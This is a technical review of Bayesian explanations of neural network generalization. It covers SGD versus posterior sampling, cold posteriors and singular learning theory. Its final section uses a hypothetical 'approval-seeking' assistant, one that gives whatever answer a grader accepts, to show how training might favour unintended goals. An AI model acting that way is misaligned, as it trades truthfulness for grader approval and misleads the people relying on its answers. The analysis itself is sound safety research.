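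Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared functions instead of weights. They trained a two-hidden-layer, fully connected network a million times to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Each run used 10,000 training images and stopped after the first pass with no training errors. They recorded the labels each network gave 100 test images and treated each list of 100 labels as a function. About 10^30 such lists are possible. The share of runs that ended at a given list estimates SGD's probability of finding that function.

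They estimated the posterior probabilities using the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide version of the network. For squared-error loss, they drew a million samples from the exact posterior and converted these into labels. For cross-entropy loss, they needed a rougher method, expectation propagation. The table shows the squared-error results and those of a second experiment, in which they randomized a fifth of the training labels and used 50 test images.

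| | Correct training labels | 20% random training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error, posterior samples | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Average test error, trained networks | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Posterior probability held by functions that both methods found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Training probability held by functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 24.3% |

With correct labels, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the probabilities the two methods gave a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The team found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a text model on IMDB, and several variants of SGD.

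When some labels were random, training still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but most runs ended at functions with low posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues think that SGD behaves like posterior sampling only when posterior probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude. Random labels reduce these differences, so other influences on SGD matter more.

Some of these influences matter even with correct labels. When the team trained the MNIST network with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The posterior does not depend on the batch size, so it cannot explain this change. The team calls such differences second-order, which is reasonable for explaining why networks generalize at all, but less so for predicting which of several plausible functions training will find.

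The agreement is also less surprising than the figure of 10^30 suggests. The team found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole list is close to a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will therefore agree about most lists. Still, not every accurate method passes the test. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with tiny steps in an infinitely wide network, had an average error of 1.69%, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

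### Guessing weights until they fit the data

If the prior over functions is the main reason networks generalize, a network should generalize even without SGD. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this with "guess-and-check", which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. They used a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The guessed networks were about as accurate on test images as those trained with SGD. They proposed the "volume hypothesis", which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that don't.

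This similarity depends on how Chiang and colleagues made the comparison. They rescaled the weights of all the networks, then compared only networks with similar training losses. In slides about the paper, they acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, because guess-and-check mostly finds networks with higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that SGD had also started from unsuitable weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy and guess-and-check reached 82.8%. With the usual scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check's accuracy barely changed. Large weights produce large raw scores, so the cross-entropy is tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD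 stops with the class boundary still close to the training images.

Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, and SGD improved almost all of them. Widening the networks helped SGD but not guess-and-check. Extra depth hurt guess-and-check and never helped SGD. With so few examples, therefore, most networks that fit the data generalize worse than the ones SGD finds. Peleg and Hein also object that the Gaussian process in the 2020 comparison describes infinitely wide networks, not practical ones.

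In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) attribute the guess-and-check result to the architecture. They could reproduce it with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but not with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. This is compatible with Peleg and Hein's findings, because guessing works only if the architecture favours suitable functions, and SGD can still improve on guessing.

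Guess-and-check soon becomes impractical because each extra training example makes a successful guess rarer. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a physics method that can estimate how common even extremely rare configurations are. They used it to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Unusually, every weight in their networks was either −1 or 1. The table shows test accuracy for the simplest of their three networks on all ten MNIST digits.

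| Training images | Typical network that fits the data | SGD | Gradient descent on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead fell from 27 percentage points to 7, and it shrank in most other cases too. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and often found that typical networks that fit the training data generalized at least as well as those found by SGD.

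The trend is weaker than it looks, because gaps in accuracy tend to shrink as every method improves. With 30 images, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on the full dataset, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. More data clearly improve the typical fitting network, but these results don't establish that it catches up with gradient descent.

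There is a mathematical reason why typical fitting networks generalize at all. If a small network can explain the data, a larger one can compute the same function in an exponentially large number of ways, so that function takes up a lot of space. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a result of this kind for weights that take only a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights. Suppose a network of width w and depth d explains the data, and someone picks a network of width W and depth D at random from all those that fit n training examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its error is at most about

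wdWD / n

For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the larger network has about 9 million weights. The bound therefore depends much less on the larger network's size than it would if it scaled with the number of weights.

Gradient descent can still generalize better than guess-and-check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proved that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, guess-and-check generalizes worse as width grows and becomes inferior to gradient descent. Guess-and-check generalizes better as depth grows.

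### The marginal likelihood as an explanation

The success rate of guess-and-check is itself a Bayesian quantity. Suppose the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit every training label and 0 for all others. The marginal likelihood, P(S), of a training set S is then the total prior probability of the functions that fit, which is the chance that a single guess succeeds. Mingard and colleagues' 2025 paper connects it to generalization through a PAC-Bayes bound. For m training examples, the bound is roughly

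test error ≤ −ln P(S) / m

If one in a million functions drawn from the prior fits 100 training examples, the test error should be at most about 14%. If the labels are coin flips and the prior gives every labeling equal probability, then P(S), the probability of drawing a function that fits, is 2^(−100). The bound is then 69%, which is useless because random guessing has an error of 50%.

Wilson and Izmailov similarly argue that generalization depends on which functions the prior allows and how it spreads its probability among them. A network can be flexible enough to fit random labels and still generalize well, provided its prior gives far more probability to the kinds of labels found in real data. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes the related point that the marginal likelihood penalizes needless complexity even if the modeller expresses no preference for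 simple models.

Wilson (2025) extends this reasoning in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that generalization in large networks needs no special theory. A learner can use a very flexible set of functions and still generalize if it has a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit the data. Older frameworks such as PAC-Bayes already cover this case, and other kinds of models show the same supposedly mysterious behaviour. The argument requires only this soft preference, so it does not depend on SGD sampling from the posterior or on T = 1 giving the best predictions.

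The marginal likelihood is a less reliable guide when researchers use it to choose between models. Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, show that it can be negatively correlated with generalization, and that tuning a model's settings to maximize it can cause both underfitting and overfitting. The reason is easiest to see by splitting it into successive predictions:

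log p(D) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The early terms measure how well the model predicts after seeing almost no data, which matters little to someone who will use it only after training.

The earlier example with one unknown number shows how misleading the marginal likelihood can be. Its four observations average 1. Widening the prior's variance from 1 to 10,000 makes those observations about 60 times less probable, because the wide prior puts most of its probability on values of θ far from zero. But the posterior mean moves from 0.8 to almost exactly 1. If θ is 1, the model with the much lower marginal likelihood makes the better prediction. Lotfi and colleagues recommend a conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms. They find it follows generalization more closely but call it only a partial remedy.

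### What temperature does to an all-or-nothing likelihood

Mingard and colleagues define their posterior with an all-or-nothing likelihood, which guess-and-check also uses. Tempering this likelihood doesn't change the posterior, because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any positive power. But temperature matters a great deal with cross-entropy. If one network gives a training label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.90, the first gets 1.1 times the weight of the second when T = 1, but about 14,000 times the weight when T = 0.01.

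The two likelihoods also favour different networks. Marek and colleagues found that a ResNet-20 sampled at T = 1 with the ordinary likelihood classified only 88% of its augmented CIFAR-10 training images correctly. An all-or-nothing likelihood excludes any network with a training error. Researchers measured the cold posterior effect with cross-entropy, so it does not directly test the claim that SGD resembles sampling from the functions that fit the data.

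Cooling the whole posterior also cools the prior, so the argument has to account for any change in the prior. The uniform prior that Chiang and colleagues used doesn't change, because a flat distribution stays flat when raised to a power. Cooling a Gaussian prior multiplies the weights drawn from it by √T, which can change the classifier, depending on the architecture.

Consider a network with L layers, no bias terms and no shortcut connections. It uses ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies every raw score by c^L. The highest score stays the highest, so the network assigns the same labels. The posterior over classifiers is therefore the same at every temperature. With three layers and T = 0.01, the scores shrink to a thousandth of their size, which makes the network far less confident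 without changing any label.

Bias terms break this symmetry. In a two-layer network with a bias only at the output, the weights' contribution to the score is multiplied by c², but the bias is multiplied only by c. Suppose a positive score means "cat", and for one image the weights contribute 0.5 and the bias −0.2. The score is 0.3, so the network answers "cat". At T = 0.01, c is 0.1, so the contributions become 0.005 and −0.02, the score becomes −0.015, and the network no longer answers "cat". In deeper networks, the output bias has even more influence, so cooling favours networks that give every image the same label. Shortcut connections cause a similar problem because the signal that skips a layer does not shrink with that layer's weights, although normalization can offset this.

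In a tanh network, cooling can drastically change the prior over functions. At T = 1/64, the weights shrink by a factor of eight, which would turn the wide prior from the 2025 experiments into the narrow one that strongly favours simple functions. This change in the prior could produce a cold posterior effect even with an all-or-nothing likelihood.

The argument has another gap. In the 2020 study, SGD and posterior sampling agreed most closely under squared-error loss, for which the team used a Gaussian likelihood. Cooling that whole posterior narrows it around the same mean, so at a very low temperature nearly every sample would produce the same 100 labels. But at T = 1, the samples and the SGD runs had 913 functions in common, so SGD resembled a standard posterior more than a very cold one in this experiment.

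Kapoor and colleagues came closest to testing an all-or-nothing likelihood in a large image classifier. Their normalized tempered likelihood approached a step function and did not perform as well as ordinary cooling. This gives some reason to doubt that averaging over all networks that fit the training data would predict as well as a cold posterior. The evidence is weak, though, because a step function gives a gradient-based sampler little gradient information. The test also concerns an average over many networks, while the claim about SGD concerns how often single runs arrive at each function.

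### What the cold posterior effect does weaken

The effect is a more serious problem for the view that cross-entropy plus weight decay is a calibrated measure of how plausible each network is given the data. On that view, averaging the networks' predictions at T = 1 should work well, but with the usual data augmentation it does clearly worse than averaging at lower temperatures.

The success of ordinary training does not support this reading. A cold posterior is proportional to exp(−U(θ)/T), and dividing U(θ) by T does not move its minimum. Training that minimizes U(θ) would therefore have the same target whether the modeller's beliefs corresponded to T = 1 or T = 0.01. Practitioners also rarely choose weight decay to express a belief. For example, the SGD network that Wenzel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 used far stronger weight decay than the prior of their Bayesian model implies.

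Explanations that use a marginal likelihood computed from cross-entropy have the same problem, because the temperature can change which model has the higher marginal likelihood. Suppose there are ten training labels, and every network in model A gives each correct label a probability of 0.7. In model B, 1% of the prior is on networks that give each correct label a probability of 0.99, and the rest fit so badly that they contribute nothing. At temperature 1, A's marginal likelihood is about three times B's. At temperature 1/2, if the likelihood is squared and the prior is left unchanged, B's is about ten times A's.

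| Likelihood | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 0.028 | 0.009 | A |
| Cross-entropy, tempered at T = 0.1 | 3 × 10^−16 | 0.004 | B |
| All-or-nothing, any T | 1 | 0.01 | A |

If the standard likelihood assumes too much label noise, as several researchers think, its marginal likelihood will undervalue models like B. The all-or-nothing version does not depend on temperature, but it takes no account of confidence.

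The cold posterior effect does less to weaken the claim that architectures favour simple functions. It would weaken that claim if a poor prior over functions were its main cause, but standard image classifiers mostly don't need cooling when trained without data augmentation. The best evidence against the prior comes from small problems such as Noci and colleagues' two Gaussian clusters, where they suspected that Gaussian priors gave too much weight to complicated functions. A prior can do that and still strongly prefer simple functions individually. In the tanh network with large weights, the simplest functions were 10^25 times as probable as the average function, yet the prior favoured complex functions overall.

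## Singular learning theory and how temperature changes its predictions

Changing the temperature can change which of two models has the higher marginal likelihood. Singular learning theory uses marginal likelihood to compare regions of a single network's weight space, so its predictions can also change with temperature.

Singular learning theory covers models in which many weight settings give the same function. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a model regular if every setting of its parameters gives a different distribution and the loss curves upward in every direction around the best setting. Neural networks break both conditions, so they are "singular". Their posterior does not approach a Gaussian as the amount of data grows, so the usual large-sample formulas fail.

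### The free energy of a region of weights

Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly as ε^c as ε approaches zero. The exponent c is the learning coefficient. In a regular model with d parameters, c is d/2.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, compare two loss functions of two weights. For w₁² + w₂², c is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the area of good settings. For w₁²w₂⁴, c is 1/4, so halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area. The second minimum is simpler in the theory's sense because keeping the loss near its minimum requires less precision in the weights.

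The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its marginal likelihood, with the integral taken over that region alone:

F(region) = −log ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ ≈ nL + c log n

Here L is the lowest average training loss in the region, c is the learning coefficient there, and n is the number of examples. The logarithm comes from the volume law. A setting keeps most of its posterior weight only if its total loss is within about 1 of the minimum, so its average loss must be within about 1/n of L. The volume of such settings is proportional to (1/n)^c, and the negative logarithm of (1/n)^c is c log n.

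The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. When n is small, the posterior can favour a simple region with a higher loss. As n grows, nL grows faster than c log n, and the posterior moves to more complex regions that fit better. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on how much prior probability the region has.

The coefficient also governs generalization. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the expected excess test loss of the Bayesian prediction is c/n, but the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to SGD.

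### Counting the evidence differently

Tempering the likelihood divides the total loss by T, so the tolerance becomes T/n and every n in the formula becomes n/T:

F(region) ≈ nL/T + c log(n/T)

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.100 and a coefficient of 20, and region B has a loss of 0.102 and a coefficient of 10. A fits slightly better, but B is simpler. Their free energies are equal when 0.002 × n/T = 10 log(n/T), which happens at n/T of about 54,500. At T = 1 the posterior puts more mass on B until there are about 54,500 examples, while at T = 0.1 it switches to A at about 5,450.

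With 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, a small change in temperature is enough to change the winner:

| T | n/T | Free energy of A minus that of B | Preferred region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 75 | B |
| 1 | 50,000 | 8.2 | B |
| 0.9 | 55,556 | −1.9 | A |
| 0.1 | 500,000 | −869 | A |

At T = 1, B is about 3,600 times as probable as A. The prediction thus depends on how much evidence each example provides. Some explanations of the cold posterior effect hold that cold posteriors predict better because the standard likelihood undercounts the evidence. If so, the switch points calculated at T = 1 come too late.

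Cooling does not fully reproduce the effect of a larger dataset. Suppose the difference between the two regions' losses varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the switch point, A's total advantage in loss is 109. With 54,500 real examples, the random error in that advantage is about 23, but with 5,450 examples that each count ten times, it is about 74. The switch in a cold posterior could therefore come much earlier or later than the formula predicts.

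Temperature matters less when two solutions have the same loss. *Patterning* (2026) says that the coefficient determines which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this idea to grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later learns a general rule. If A and B had equal losses, their free energies would differ by 10 log(n/T). With 50,000 examples, the difference is 108 at T = 1 and 131 at T = 0.1, so the posterior favours B at both temperatures.

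However, the losses must be very nearly equal. If they differ by 0.0001, the switch comes at n/T of about 1.4 million. A posterior on 50,000 examples would reach that point at a temperature of about 0.035, which is within the range researchers have used for cold posteriors.

### Measuring the coefficient at a warm temperature

Exact learning coefficients are known for only a few kinds of model, so researchers estimate them by sampling. In a regular model, a posterior at temperature T has an average total loss of about T/2 above the minimum for each parameter. The general result replaces d/2 with c:

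average total loss ≈ nL + cT

Subtracting the total loss at the minimum and dividing by T therefore gives an estimate of c. The usual choice is T = log n, which is about 10.8 for 50,000 examples and so gives a warm posterior.

Watanabe chose T = log n to estimate the free energy of the whole model. At this temperature, the average total loss is nL + c log n, which matches the free energy to leading order. One sampling run is then enough, whereas the direct method needs runs at many temperatures.

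He also proved that the temperature at which the two quantities match exactly is always above 1. If β = 1/T, the free energy at T = 1 equals the integral of the average total loss over β from 0 to 1. The average loss falls steadily as β rises, so it equals that integral at exactly one β between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a temperature above 1.

Warm sampling also reduces the relative noise. In Watanabe's theorem, the part of the loss used to estimate c grows in proportion to T, while the leading random error from the choice of dataset grows only as √T. The theorem holds when the temperature is any constant multiple of log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that researchers often use temperatures other than log n because their samplers work better at them.

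This use of a warm posterior does not conflict with the cold posterior effect, because researchers use the sampled networks to measure the shape of the loss around a solution, not to make predictions.

Lau and colleagues adapted the method to a single trained network. They start SG-MCMC at the trained weights and add a Gaussian term that pulls the sampler towards them, so that it explores only the surrounding region. They tested the estimates on deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only linear functions, because their exact coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights.

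They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with various SGD settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. The coefficient can therefore differ between solutions with similar training loss. The posterior doesn't depend on these settings, so the differences must come from SGD.

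A function with a low coefficient also need not be simple by any outside standard. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 for the identity and only 1/16 for the lookup table, because changing w near 0 hardly affects the output. They accept Joar Skalse's 2023 objection that a preference for low coefficients cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. An explanation also has to show that simple functions have low coefficients in real architectures.

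### Polygons in the posterior and in training

The clearest test of the free energy formula uses a toy model small enough for exact calculation. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 18 weights that compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is active at a time. The network represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, and a pentagon leaves one out.

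| Solution | Loss | Learning coefficient | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

Chen and colleagues included the prior term, which is half the sum of the squared weights, and predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at 601 examples. They then sampled the posterior with a variant of HMC, using ten datasets at each size. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples.

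This is good evidence that the formula can describe a real posterior at a finite sample size. The smaller terms also matter, because leaving out the prior term would move the predicted switch to about 445.

Because the formula includes a prior term, its prediction depends on whether cooling applies to the whole posterior or only to the likelihood. At T = 0.1, tempering only the likelihood puts the predicted switch at about 60 examples. Cooling the whole posterior also multiplies the prior term by ten, which penalizes the hexagon's larger weights more heavily and delays the switch to about 190. The formula may be inaccurate for such small datasets, but the two operations can favour different solutions.

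Chen and colleagues then trained the model with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started it near high-loss solutions with four corners so that transitions would be easier to see. The loss stayed level for long periods between sudden drops, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop. The level periods corresponded to polygons from the family that appeared in the posterior.

However, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable with 1,000 examples. A different temperature would not explain this discrepancy well, since cooling the likelihood would favour the hexagon even more. They suggest that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or a barrier of high loss separates them.

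They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior. Their calculations support it for most of the transitions they saw and are inconclusive for two. But the hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy. If we ignore the smaller terms, any change that lowers the loss and raises the coefficient has a Bayesian counterpart at some dataset size. The hypothesis also doesn't predict whether or when a transition will occur in training.

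### Stages and temporary solutions in transformers

In larger models, researchers can estimate the coefficient during training but cannot calculate it exactly. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimates levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

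The language model's training had five stages. In the first 900 steps it learned which word fragments tend to follow each other, and by step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences. Over the next two stages, which ended at step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage. A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, was trained on regression problems. Its training also had five stages, and the researchers found changes in the first four.

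The match is suggestive, but Hoogland and colleagues chose the boundaries first and then searched many measures for changes, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The coefficient also fell during one stage of the language model's training and two stages of the regression model's, whereas in the usual Bayesian sequence it rises as the loss falls. The theory allows a fall at constant loss, because that would also lower the free energy, but they say that a full explanation is still missing.

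In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific prediction. They trained a transformer with 2.65 million weights on sequences of input-output pairs. Each sequence came from one of M linear functions, and the transformer had to predict each output from the earlier pairs.

It could do this by memorizing the M functions and working out which one applied, or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works on new functions. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training functions, but it should need a higher coefficient as M grows. The free energy formula then favours ridge regression at first and memorization later.

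| Number of functions, M | What the formula suggests | What training did |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Memorization from the start | Went straight to memorization |
| 16 to 128 | Ridge regression, then memorization | Approached ridge regression, then memorized |
| 182 and 256 | Ridge regression, then memorization much later | Ended between the two |
| 362 or more | Ridge regression, then memorization eventually | Reached ridge regression and stayed there |

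The estimated coefficients broadly agreed with this explanation. The memorizing networks' coefficient rose with M and passed ridge regression's coefficient at about the values of M where the temporary solution began to appear. But it stopped rising above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected.

The last row of the table is a bigger problem because the trained transformers never left ridge regression, even though the Bayesian posterior must eventually favor the solution with lower loss, given enough data. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training may have been too short, that the network may have lacked capacity or lost its ability to change, or that training follows a different rule from the posterior. It is hard to judge whether training was too short because the formula uses the number of examples, the experiment measures progress in training steps, and no established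 rule converts one into the other.

### Estimates in language models with billions of weights

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) looks for an independent check on estimates of the learning coefficient, c, in large models. It proves that, in a suitable code, a description of a model precise enough to encode n examples well has a length of about c log n. A network with a lower coefficient should therefore be easier to compress.

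Researchers compressed language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points in training. One method was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with higher estimated learning coefficients were generally harder to compress, and for quantization the relationship was linear over much of training.

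*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* raises doubts about what the estimates measure at this size. In the one-billion-weight Pythia model, the usual pull towards the trained weights was too weak to stop the sampler from moving individual weights by several times their normal size and changing the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the sampler's results reflected little except the pull itself.

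Both results can be true, because quantization also disturbs all the weights at once. An estimate based on large disturbances could therefore track compressibility well without measuring the learning coefficient, which concerns arbitrarily small tolerances.

In the same work, the researchers compared the shape of the loss with the model's internal mechanisms. The model's task was to predict the right closing bracket in nested sequences. The researchers first intervened on parts of the model to identify which ones did this, then measured all 144 components (attention heads and the feed-forward blocks between them) at 154 points in training.

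When the loss became more sharply curved around a component's weights, removing that component tended to do more damage. The median rank correlation between the two changes was 0.51, but most of it came from a trend that all the components shared. Researchers can also compute this ordinary curvature without singular learning theory. The number of constrained directions, which is more closely related to the learning coefficient, tracked changes across the components as a group but not the growth of a component that already belonged to the bracket circuit.

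### Why SGD might follow the free energy

The main objection to all these applications is that SGD does not sample from the posterior. SGD follows one path and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy, whereas the posterior weighs every region by its volume. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, accepts that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer singular solutions. Lau and colleagues likewise say that the coefficient's role in determining what a network learns has a rigorous basis only for Bayesian learning.

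Larsson partly answers this by studying gradient descent with added noise of equal strength in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate. After the loss reaches zero, the noise keeps moving the weights among settings with zero loss. His results suggest that the noise pulls the weights towards settings with lower learning coefficients, and that the pull becomes extremely strong near those settings.

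The loss x⁴y², for example, is zero everywhere on both axes. Away from the origin, the coefficient is 1/2 along the x-axis and 1/4 along the y-axis. Weights that start on the x-axis wander along it until they reach the y-axis, and then stay on the y-axis.

In Larsson's model, a small learning rate acts like a low temperature on a fixed dataset. The result therefore fits the free energy formula, in which cooling does not reverse the preference between solutions with equal loss. But Larsson has not proved that the process converges to the motion he describes. The noise in his model is also simpler than that of SGD, and the theory requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU units.

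Others argue that SGD is closer to Bayesian learning than it looks, which fits the evidence that SGD often finds functions at roughly their posterior probabilities. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material in which some regions are hard to enter. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which weights it can reach. That adjustment could explain the missing move from pentagon to hexagon. The adjustment also means that predicting what SGD will do requires both an estimate of the barriers and a value for the temperature.

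One can make a more modest reply by giving up the claim that training draws samples from the whole posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a "local Bayesian model" and uses it to study the network at that point. The coefficient is then a legitimate measurement whatever path SGD took, but this approach cannot predict which neighbourhood SGD will enter next.

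The free energy formula is also asymptotic, so it is guaranteed to be accurate only as n grows without limit. Chen and colleagues respond that it worked with about 600 examples in their model. But that model had 18 weights and known coefficients, whereas in a ResNet-20 the prior term can be about as large as the training loss. In the two-region example with n = 50,000, a difference of just over 8 in the terms the formula leaves out would be enough to reverse the preference at T = 1.

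## Whether Bayesian accounts can predict which behaviours or goals training produces

People who build AI systems want to know how a trained network will behave in situations its training did not cover, and whether it will pursue goals that its developers did not intend. A posterior assigns a probability to every function, and each function specifies outputs on unfamiliar inputs, so a Bayesian account of training could in principle answer both questions. Several arguments about the goals of future AI systems, most of them informal, already have this form.

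### What such a prediction needs

A Bayesian prediction about untested behaviour needs three things:

- a known prior over behaviours in situations absent from training
- a correct count of the evidence, meaning how far each training example should shift the odds
- training that follows the posterior, so that developers get each behaviour about as often as its probability suggests

Suppose developers train an assistant on questions, and a grader marks its answers. A truthful assistant gives the correct answer, while an approval-seeking one gives whatever answer the grader will accept. If the grader makes no mistakes during training, both dispositions produce the same answers and fit the data equally well. If the prior odds are 3:1 in favour of truthfulness, the posterior odds are also 3:1, however many examples there are. Tempering the likelihood doesn't change these odds, because it raises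 the likelihood ratio to a power, and that ratio is 1.

Cooling the whole posterior does change the odds, because it also raises the prior to the power 1/T. The odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1 at T = 0.5, and to about 59,000:1 at T = 0.1. These odds apply when the prior is placed directly on the two dispositions. If the prior is over weights instead, each disposition occupies a region of weight space, and the result depends on the prior's shape. A uniform prior would leave the odds at 3:1, while a Gaussian would tend to shift them towards the disposition that needs smaller weights.

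Now suppose the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers, so that approval-seeking fits the data slightly better and makes each training label about 1% more probable, an advantage of 0.01 nats per example. Over 1,000 examples, this adds up to 10 nats and shifts the odds in its favour by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If each example should count for only a tenth as much, the factor is e^1, or about 2.7.

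| Weight of each example | Shift towards approval-seeking | Final odds, starting from 3:1 for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000:1 | 7,300:1 for approval-seeking |
| 0.1 | 2.7:1 | 1.1:1 for truthfulness |

The prediction reverses when each training example is given a weight of about 0.11. Explanations of the cold posterior effect differ by far more than a factor of ten on what this weight should be, so the uncertainty is large enough to change the prediction.

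The best evidence that training follows the posterior is the 2020 comparison by Mingard and colleagues. But its test images came from the same source as the training images, so it does not show whether SGD and the posterior also agree in unfamiliar situations.

### Networks tested on altered images

The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They altered the CIFAR-10 test images in 16 ways, each at five intensities. Their average of 720 networks sampled at T = 1 did better than SGD on the original images but worse than a single SGD network on most of the altered ones. On the most heavily pixelated images, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for SGD.

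They reproduced the problem with a small fully connected network on MNIST by adding Gaussian noise to the test digits. The methods did about equally well on clean digits, but at a high noise level the SGD network was still right almost 60% of the time, while a single network sampled at T = 1 was right only about 20% of the time. Because this compares single networks, it bears on the claim that ordinary training resembles posterior sampling. A draw from the standard posterior poorly predicted how the SGD network would do on noisy digits. At T = 0.001, HMC did about as well as SGD.

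*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to the prior. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs between training and use. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so their value is zero in every training image. The weights on those pixels therefore don't affect the likelihood, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Every sampled network has random weights there, so noise in the corners sends a random signal into the later layers. In an SGD network, weight decay shrinks these weights to zero, and the network ignores the corners. Without weight decay, they would stay at their starting values.

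These weights are a real case of two dispositions that fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Tempering only the likelihood would leave the weights just as random, but cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.01 makes them ten times smaller if the prior is Gaussian. More images of the same kind would not constrain these weights. McLatchie and colleagues proved that temperature stops affecting predictions once the posterior concentrates, but a posterior can't concentrate in a direction that the data don't constrain.

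The same reasoning applies to any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant across the training images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this on MNIST. In directions where the training images hardly varied, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly. Noise in those directions hurt the Bayesian average but not the SGD network, while noise in the directions of greatest variation affected the two about equally. The theory was developed after the failure it explains, but it correctly predicted which kinds of noise would hurt the Bayesian average.

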